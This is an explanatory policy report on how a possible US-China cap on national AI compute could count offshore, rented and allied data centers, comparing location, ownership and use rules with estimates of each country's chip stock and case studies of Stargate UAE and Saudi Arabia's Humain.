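# Counting offshore data centers and allied compute toward national AI compute caps

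## What a national compute cap would count

A national compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI computing power that counts against one state. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. No international cap of this kind was in force in early December 2026. If the United States and China negotiated one, they would need to set a number for each side and decide which data centers count toward each total. A data center can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and spend most of its time training a Chinese company's model. An attribution rule is the treaty clause that determines whose cap such a data center counts against.

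### Chips, data centers and rented compute

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve its output. Running the model means using those numbers to compute a response to each new question. Both require an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, and AI chips (also called accelerators or GPUs) do many of these operations at a time. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis of chip exports by the think tank IFP, reports that chips of the H100's generation still powered some of the largest US data centers at the end of 2025.

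Developers of leading models wire thousands of these chips together into a cluster and house it in a data center, a building that supplies electricity and removes heat. One H100 draws up to 700 watts. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in its reference page *NVIDIA H100 SXM* that the total is about 1,370 watts per chip when its share of the surrounding processors, network equipment and cooling is included.

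The company that uses the chips often did not buy them. In cloud rental, a customer sends work over the internet to a provider's chips and pays by the hour or reserves a block of capacity for years. A customer that reserves compute in a data center it does not own is a tenant. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Tan adds that, as of May 2026, US law allowed Chinese firms to rent this way even from data centers inside the United States. In co-location, the building's owner leases space, power and cooling to a firm that brings its own servers and may rent them to others.

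Leading AI companies commonly rent compute too. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI rented most of their compute in 2026. Conversely, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use a large part of Google's chips because Google rents them to other firms or uses them for other work.

### Units of compute

Chip counts would be a poor basis for a treaty because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. (In 8-bit operations, each number occupies 8 bits of memory. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations per second as an H100, so a million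 of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP): a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. For the H100 the sum starts from the specification sheet, where NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it the rate is half as high, as University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of the university's own cluster, points out. So:

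1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP.

The 16-bit calculation gives the same answer, since the H100 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. On newer chips, the result can depend on the bit length used. According to IFP's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many 4-bit as 8-bit operations, so its TPP is 50% higher if the regulator uses the 4-bit rate (3 × 4 = 12, against 1 × 8 = 8), while its H100e score stays the same. A treaty would therefore have to specify the unit as well as the limit.

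Both units measure what the hardware could do at full speed, whether it is busy or idle. A cap written in H100e would limit the stock of machines, much as arms treaties have limited missile launchers, but would not restrict how the machines were used. It would also need to set a date for the count, because the stock grows quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

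### Limits proposed so far

Most published proposals would limit something other than a nation's total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Four name thresholds for training compute or processing speed, and none sets a ceiling for a country. Two of the eight would also cap chip production. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and keep clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents in monitored facilities. Such a training limit is far from a cap on capacity, since 100,000 H100 equivalents running at their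 rated peak would perform 10^24 operations in about 84 minutes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals in this field "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI, but about subjects other than compute caps. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

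### Who has a claim to a cluster

At least seven parties can have some hold on a single cluster, and they may come from seven countries.

The host state is the country where the data center stands. Its inspectors can enter the building, its grid supplies the power, and it may regulate what happens inside under the territorial principle of law. The landlord owns the building. The chip owner has bought the processors, often through a local subsidiary, and the ultimate parent, the company at the top of that ownership chain, may have its headquarters on another continent. The operator runs the machines day to day or sells the cloud service on them. The chip owner and operator are frequently the same firm, but in co-location the landlord, chip owner and operator can be three separate companies.

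A second principle of international law, nationality, lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far that principle might reach, using public information on who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. The paper uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects disclose their chips. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024 and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. Still, it suggests that a large part of the computing capacity in other countries may be subject to American law as well as local law. Legal authority is weaker than control, however, since Richardson and colleagues note that a government's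 power to obtain data or restrict a customer's use depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

The tenant decides what the chips compute. The end users of the finished model can be in any number of countries, and the mix changes by the hour, so a cap that assigned compute by users' country would need continual recounting. The users' governments may still have an interest in the data center, particularly where it stores their citizens' data.

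The last party is the state that controls the supply of chips, which can attach conditions to a sale long before anybody switches the machines on. The United States does this through export licences. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department, opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth also stays under a set limit. Among its conditions:

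- The exporter must list remote users who are in China or one of seven other named places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that US customers have received for use at home.

The Bureau presumes refusal for most other sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are located. A single US regulation therefore already takes into account where chips go, who ultimately owns the buyer and who logs in remotely. But it regulates sales and does not assign clusters to any nation's compute total.

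### Three ways to count

Under the location rule, compute counts against the host state, whoever owns or rents it. Writers also call this a jurisdiction-based or territorial rule.

Under the ownership rule, compute counts toward the cap of the home state of the company that owns or controls the chips. If several investors share a cluster, the parties must either assign all of it to the controlling owner's home state or divide it among the investors' home states by shareholding.

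The use rule counts compute toward the cap of the tenant's home state. If a cluster has several tenants, the rule divides its compute among their home states according to the capacity each tenant has reserved.

Published statistics already use different counting rules. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) "tracks ownership, not usage", so its total for China excludes compute that Chinese companies rent offshore, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) groups machines by the country where they are located, but cautions that location does not necessarily determine who uses them. A negotiator who used a national total from either dataset would also be adopting its counting rule.

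### The example cluster

A hypothetical data center illustrates the differences. It has a capacity of 100,000 H100e and is in a third country that has no cap of its own. An American company controls it and owns 60%, and local investors own the other 40%. A Chinese firm rents 50% of the capacity, an American AI laboratory rents 30% and local firms rent 20%.

If the chips were all H100s, the site would draw about 137 megawatts, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of power per chip. At the same firm's hourly rates, which run from $1.17 to $1.78 depending on the type of provider, the chips would cost between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to conceal them, and that a data center of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal. Both sides would therefore probably know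 that the cluster exists, and would disagree about whose it is.

| Attribution rule | Counts against the US | Counts against China | Counts against the host state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Ownership, by control | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership, by share | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Use | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000, but the host state has no cap, so any compute in the last column falls under no cap. The location rule puts the whole cluster there. An American company could build ten more like it in the same country without using any of the US allowance, and Chinese firms could rent half of each without using any of China's. Ownership by control counts the whole cluster toward the US cap, including the half used by a Chinese tenant. Only the use rule counts any of it toward China's cap.

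In the case shown in the table, the United States does best under the location rule and worst under ownership by control, while China does equally well under every rule except use. Some of the two governments' preferences would reverse if a Chinese company owned the cluster and American firms rented it. Each government would presumably judge a rule by its effect on all the clusters it cares about, including those it expects to build.

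None of the three rules settles how to treat allies' compute. Suppose the host state is a close partner of the United States. The location rule would leave its 100,000 H100e outside both caps, and Chinese negotiators could object that an ally's compute is available to Washington when Washington needs it. They might ask to add it to the American total, or seek compensation in the form of an extra allowance for China. This is an inference, but there is a precedent in the Soviet Union's demand to count British and French nuclear forces. The analogy with missiles is imperfect, however, because a Chinese firm is using half of this ally's cluster.

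## How much the US and Chinese totals depend on the counting rule

Most of the available figures for national compute totals come from outside researchers, who piece them together from company accounts, customs records, court cases and press reports. Most of the figures describe the stock of chips at the end of 2025. Their margins of error are wide, but they show that the choice of attribution rule affects China's total far more than the American one.

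### China's total

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds up chips that Chinese buyers imported legally, chips smuggled into China, chips made by Chinese companies, and chips in other countries that Chinese users reach through the cloud.

| Supply | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
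| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives 90% confidence for each range except the one for remote access, which has no stated probability. The low and high ends of the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so if the errors are independent, the true 90% range is narrower.

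The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. It is firmest for legal imports, because the sellers (mainly Nvidia, with some sales by AMD) are public companies whose filings give a good idea of what they sold to China. For domestic chips, ChinaTalk multiplies shipments by rated speed to get 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei accounts for about 700,000. It is unclear whether Chinese chips reach their rated speed in practice.

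ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and remote access with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each unknown input at random from a plausible range, calculate a total, and repeat this many thousands of times to find the median and the spread. Reports of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell Nvidia chips to China raised ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

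China's total under the location rule is about 1.8 million H100e, the sum of the three supplies inside the country. Under the use rule, the total is 2.8 million, or 56% more. An ownership total probably lies between the two, because the remote-access row includes both Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and capacity that Chinese firms rent from foreign companies.

A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure by location, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations.

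ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the remote pool for large training runs, citing latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. This seems a weak reason to discount rented chips, because most traffic during training passes between chips in the same cluster and the distance to the engineers matters little. China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

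Nobody knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. Starting from deals that journalists had reported by May 2026, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated about 670,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure is higher, partly because its simulation includes a multiplier for undiscovered access. Using King's figure, China's total would be 2.5 million H100e if compute were counted by who uses it, 37% more than if it were counted by location.

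King also calculated an upper bound, starting from the 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud service leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million. King thinks 9 million differs greatly from what has been reported and that, if the reports are accurate, 670,000 is probably close to the truth.

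King finds that renting could be adding over 60% to China's compute, which implies a stock of only about 1.1 million H100e before renting. This is close to Epoch AI's ownership count, which gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker it counts. Removing smuggled chips and other Chinese makers' chips from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million leaves about 1.2 million, so ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree mainly about what to include.

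Smuggled chips are a problem for every counting rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 largely because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation.

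Later evidence suggests the Chinese total is higher. In September 2026 Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If these were all H100s drawing 1,370 watts each with their supporting equipment, they would amount to about 1.1 million H100e. That conversion is rough because newer chips do more work per watt and some of these may have arrived in 2026. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the coverage is thin.

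ChinaTalk also approached the total from the demand side, by asking how much compute China's AI services need. The analyst, who had not seen the supply-side result, estimated that answering users' requests keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips on this duty are active about 55% of the time, so the job takes about 431,000 of them. Training adds about 128,000, which brings the minimum to roughly 558,000. The final step assumes that only 20% of the whole Chinese fleet is working at a given moment, because many chips are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs:

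558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

The match with the supply-side total is weaker support than it seems, because the result depends on the share of the fleet assumed to be working. With 10% working, the answer would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million, which is about what ChinaTalk finds inside China alone. The starting point also resembles a count by use, since Chinese companies can run their workloads on chips at home or abroad, but the 20% refers to chips that China has bought. The calculation therefore cannot establish how much compute Chinese firms rent.

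### The American total

The world total of about 20 million H100e counts chips sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply the large majority of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at that date, assuming a chip takes about one quarter to go from sale to service. The difference of 4 million is larger than the central estimate of China's total under any counting rule. A treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts from the day it is sold or the day it starts operating.

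The stock has grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all AI compute inside China.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share is 14.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had another 0.85 million and Elon Musk's xAI 0.55 million. The American total under the ownership rule is therefore at least 15.6 million. About 3 million H100e have no identified owner. Smaller cloud companies, some of them outside the United States, probably hold much of this, and smugglers took some of it to China.

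The newest count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is by location. It reported in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. The American share has been rising, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026 according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release. Applying the cumulative shares to the 20 million H100e gives about 14.4 million for the United States and 2.0 million for China. These figures are approximate because the shares include chips from 2026, but the Chinese figure is close to ChinaTalk's.

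The other 3.6 million H100e would be in third countries. The data center review by Richardson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of this compute American companies control. They account for 48% of investment value across all projects and 56% among projects with reported AI applications. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value and almost none of the AI-related value, although Richardson and colleagues warn that these figures are probably too low.

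If the US shares also held for chips, American companies would operate 1.7 to 2.0 million H100e in third countries, which a location rule would exclude from the American total. Adding these to the 14.4 million at home gives 16.1 to 16.4 million, which is consistent with the ownership figure of at least 15.6 million. This check is loose because it assumes that American companies own every chip in the United States, that operators own their chips, and that investment data ending in the third quarter of 2024 still describe the market.

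No one has published a national total for the United States under the use rule. The closest thing is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates compute use by individual AI developers. By its estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's figure from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity the company disclosed, by working out which chips would draw that much power given what Nvidia was selling as the capacity grew. DeepMind's figure is less certain, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.6 million, because Google does not disclose what share of its chips DeepMind gets.

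The four add up to 5.5 million H100e, about a third of the compute in operation worldwide. This total leaves out most of what American companies do with AI chips, including choosing advertisements and recommending posts. But the estimates help explain why counting compute by owner or by user may give similar American totals. OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from other American companies, so most of the compute they rent counts as American under either rule.

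The counting rule changes national totals only when chips are rented across borders, and the companies that know how often this happens don't disclose the figures. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

The US total would fall from 15.6 million H100e under the ownership rule to roughly 14.6 million under the use rule, a drop of about 7%. This estimate assumes that American companies own all 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk lists under remote access, and that all other cross-border rentals cancel out.

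### What a fixed ratio would allow

Suppose a treaty fixes a ratio of six to one, with hypothetical caps of 18 million H100e for the United States and 3 million for China. The table uses the totals above and assumes that Chinese companies own none of the remote compute, so China's total is the same under the location and ownership rules. Figures are in millions of H100e.

| Attribution rule | US total | Left under US cap | China total | Left under China's cap |
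|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Location | 14.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ownership | 15.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Use | 14.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Counting compute by who uses it instead of who owns it moves about 1 million H100e from the American total to the Chinese one. The United States gains room equal to about 6% of its cap, while China loses room equal to 34% of its own. If China's cap is *C* and the American cap is *rC*, moving *x* H100e changes the American total by *x*/(*rC*) of its cap and the Chinese total by *x*/*C* of its cap, which is *r* times as much. The counting rule therefore matters more to the party with the smaller cap, and the difference grows as the caps become more unequal.

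Uncertainty about rentals would matter just as much. Even if the estimate of chips inside China is exactly right, ChinaTalk's range of 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e for remote access puts China's total by use between 2.4 and 3.6 million. That could be well under its 3 million cap or well over it, and neither government could tell which without data on cloud customers.

If the treaty instead fixes only the ratio, the American allowance would depend on China's actual stock. At six to one, the 1.8 million H100e inside China would allow the United States about 11 million, well below what it already has. Counting the 1 million H100e of rented chips as Chinese would raise that allowance by 6 million, to about 17 million.

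### The comparison with warships

All these sums treat every H100e as equally useful. Critics of compute limits object that computing power has no single physical measure comparable to displacement, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used to limit battleships. AI chips differ in processing speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read stored data) and speed of communication with other chips, and different tasks depend on different ones.

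Nvidia's H20 shows how serious the problem is. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, but very high memory bandwidth for a chip of that speed. Running a language model requires repeatedly reading its stored numbers from memory, so a chip with modest arithmetic power and fast memory can do this well. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for this purpose.

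Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100, on the grounds that it runs models about as well, the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e. That increase is larger than ChinaTalk's entire estimate for remote access. The choice of unit could therefore matter more to China's total than whether compute is counted by location or by use. Counting chips instead of computing power would also make a large difference. 何 gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power.

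The parties to the 1922 naval treaty needed a number they could define and check, so they used tonnage, even though it didn't measure fighting power. Their agreed definition of displacement left out fuel, and two ships of the same tonnage could differ in speed, guns and armour. Parties to a compute treaty also need such a number.

The US government has already set national chip quotas in a single unit. Under a 2025 rule that it later withdrew, each country in a middle tier that included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates this with roughly 50,000 H100s, half the size of the example cluster. The quota also had the weakness that critics would expect, because it did not count the H20, which fell below the rule's performance threshold.

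A treaty could address this with two ceilings, one for arithmetic and one for the ability to run models. The US Commerce Department's 2026 rule on chip sales to China already tests memory bandwidth as well as TPP. The second ceiling could use Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so a cap written only in H100e would miss much of the growth.

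Under two ceilings, an H20 would use little of the arithmetic allowance but much more of the other. The parties could agree on a pair of values for every chip model and have a joint commission add new models. No published treaty proposal includes such a schedule, and chip designers would still look for features it didn't count. The commission would have to work quickly, because Chinese customers bought 1.5 million H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025.

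## Counting by location: US-owned clusters in the Gulf

A location count is simple on paper. Each host state registers the AI data centers on its territory, inspectors or officials establish how many chips of each model every site holds, and a treaty body converts the chips into H100e. The host's total is:

*T* = Σ (number of chips of each model × H100e per chip), summed over every site in the country.

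The AI projects of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are a hard test of counting by location. American companies supply, run or rent much of the equipment there, but a treaty between only the United States and China would set no cap for either host country.

American companies own some Gulf clusters outright. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, a total of about 26,000 H100e. Amazon has data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. But Emirati and Saudi state-backed companies lead the largest projects, with American firms as operators, suppliers and customers.

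### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The lead company is G42, an Emirati AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

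The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that costs $30 billion. The partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. They announced that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

The cluster is meant to serve several groups of users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). OpenAI would presumably also serve its own customers from the site.

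On December 8, 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before regular service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna is about to deliver another 100 MW data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate. A location count would include that site too.

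The other 4 GW may never be built at one site. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Four of Reuters' sources expected the campus to become a network of data centers across the country, and officials were considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

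### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the national AI company, Humain, together with the state oil company Aramco. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts Aramco's stake at 49%. An ownership rule would treat Humain as Saudi whichever of the two held the majority.

Several of Humain's customers and partners are foreign. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new capacity with Nvidia chips, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain and xAI had announced a 500 MW data center in November 2025. At Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's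 *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The first customer of Humain's Neom campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Humain is also working with the American firms AMD and Cisco, and that Amazon was due to open its own Saudi cloud region in 2026. The Saudi business daily الاقتصادية reported in September that Humain plans more than 6 GW in all (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

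No reliable public figure shows how much of this is running. Humain's recent financing suggests that only a small fraction of the planned capacity is. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW.

### From megawatts to H100e

The companies announce their projects in megawatts, so a count in H100e needs a conversion. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) equates the 84 MW with about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The first of them will be from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, whose GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. One megawatt therefore supports about 800 H100e:

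1,000 ÷ 3.1 × 2.5 ≈ 800.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the older H100 gives about 730 per megawatt. The factor of 800 is probably too low for buildings that open in 2027 or later, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

| Project | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated H100e |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Built, in commissioning | 160,000 |
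| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | Under construction | 800,000 |
| UAE–US AI Campus, complete | 5 GW | Planned, perhaps at several sites | 4 million |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | up to 84 MW | First chips due in late 2026 | 67,000 |
| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW | Under construction | 80,000 |
| Oxagon, complete | 1.5 GW | Planned | 1.2 million |
| Humain's plans in total | over 6 GW | Mostly planned | over 4.8 million |

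The larger projects in the table include the smaller ones. Only the first row describes finished buildings, and its estimate assumes that G42 and its partners fill them with chips. Once they do, the location rule counts 160,000 H100e toward the Emirati total and none toward the American one.

### The licence terms

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100e. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not spell out these requirements, and in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute urged it to publish them. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, G42's allowance would use about 109 MW, a little over half of what Stargate UAE's first buildings can supply.

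In return for American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

The United States then relaxed the terms for the UAE with a rule, announced on July 10, 2026, that lets the Emirati government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies with operations in the country, such as Amazon and xAI, among the beneficiaries. The Commerce Department also promised to "favorably review" applications that involve the Emirati state investment firm MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf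 AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States received in return.

The July rule concerned the UAE, so Humain gained nothing from it. The terms may have changed since, because the department finalised another AI export rule in November, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026).

### Whose compute is it?

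A Chinese negotiator who wanted to count these clusters as American could start by citing American statements. The Commerce Department justified the chip approvals of November 2025 as promoting "continued American AI dominance". MEI argues that the United States must expand its "aggregate compute capacity" through overseas partnerships to outscale China, and it presents the Gulf as the main place to do so. If compute in Abu Dhabi helps the United States outscale China, it is hard to argue that it should count toward no country's total.

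US control over these clusters partly supports this view. OpenAI and Oracle are American companies, so the US government can regulate what they do abroad under the nationality principle. It could order them to stop a training run or to start one. It also decides whether the host country gets the next generation of chips, which matters a great deal because hardware ages within a few years. Two of Reuters' sources also placed the Stargate site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US forces.

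An Emirati or American negotiator would answer that the host controls everything the cluster physically needs. The land and electricity are Emirati. At full size, the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), and no government commits that much of its supply without keeping a say over it. Emirati police can enter the buildings, and a court or a minister could seize them. G42 answers to the national security adviser, and part of the capacity is for Emirati ministries and companies. Humain is even further from American control, because a Saudi state company owns it and the Saudi state pays for the chips and the grid connection.

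The licence argument is also weaker than it was. An export licence gives Washington the most control before the chips are delivered. After that, Washington can refuse replacements, parts and software support, but chips that are already running will keep working for years. And since July, many buyers in the UAE have not needed a licence. Washington could bring the requirement back, but that would do some harm to its relations with an ally.

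Which side is right depends on what the cap is for. This is an inference, since no published source applies either argument to a cap. If the aim is to limit the AI that each country can develop in a normal year, contracts matter most, and a large part of the Gulf's compute would count as American, including the 50 MW that Humain has set aside for its American customer. If the aim is to limit what each country could do after a treaty collapsed, possession matters more, because the United States could not rely on machines that a foreign government can switch off and Iranian missiles can reach. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes. But an Emirati seizure would not give the machines to China either.

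Under the location rule, the clusters count as Emirati and Saudi, which avoids the argument. That would be defensible if the two countries had caps of their own.

### Growth outside the caps

Under the location rule, the United States could add another 3.6 million H100e before reaching its hypothetical cap of 18 million. The complete UAE–US campus would hold about 4 million. American companies could help build it, run it and rent all of it without reducing the 3.6 million that the United States could still add at home. If the campus counted as American, it would put the country about 0.4 million over its cap.

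Humain's full plan would add 4.8 million H100e. Together the two programmes come to 8.8 million, almost half the American cap and about three times ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute that China has at home and rents abroad. Most of this capacity has only been announced, and Emirati and Saudi users would take some of it. But the treaty would make the plans more attractive, because a company that has reached the limit at home would have a strong reason to build its next cluster in a country without one. It could even ship existing chips there to make room for new ones at home.

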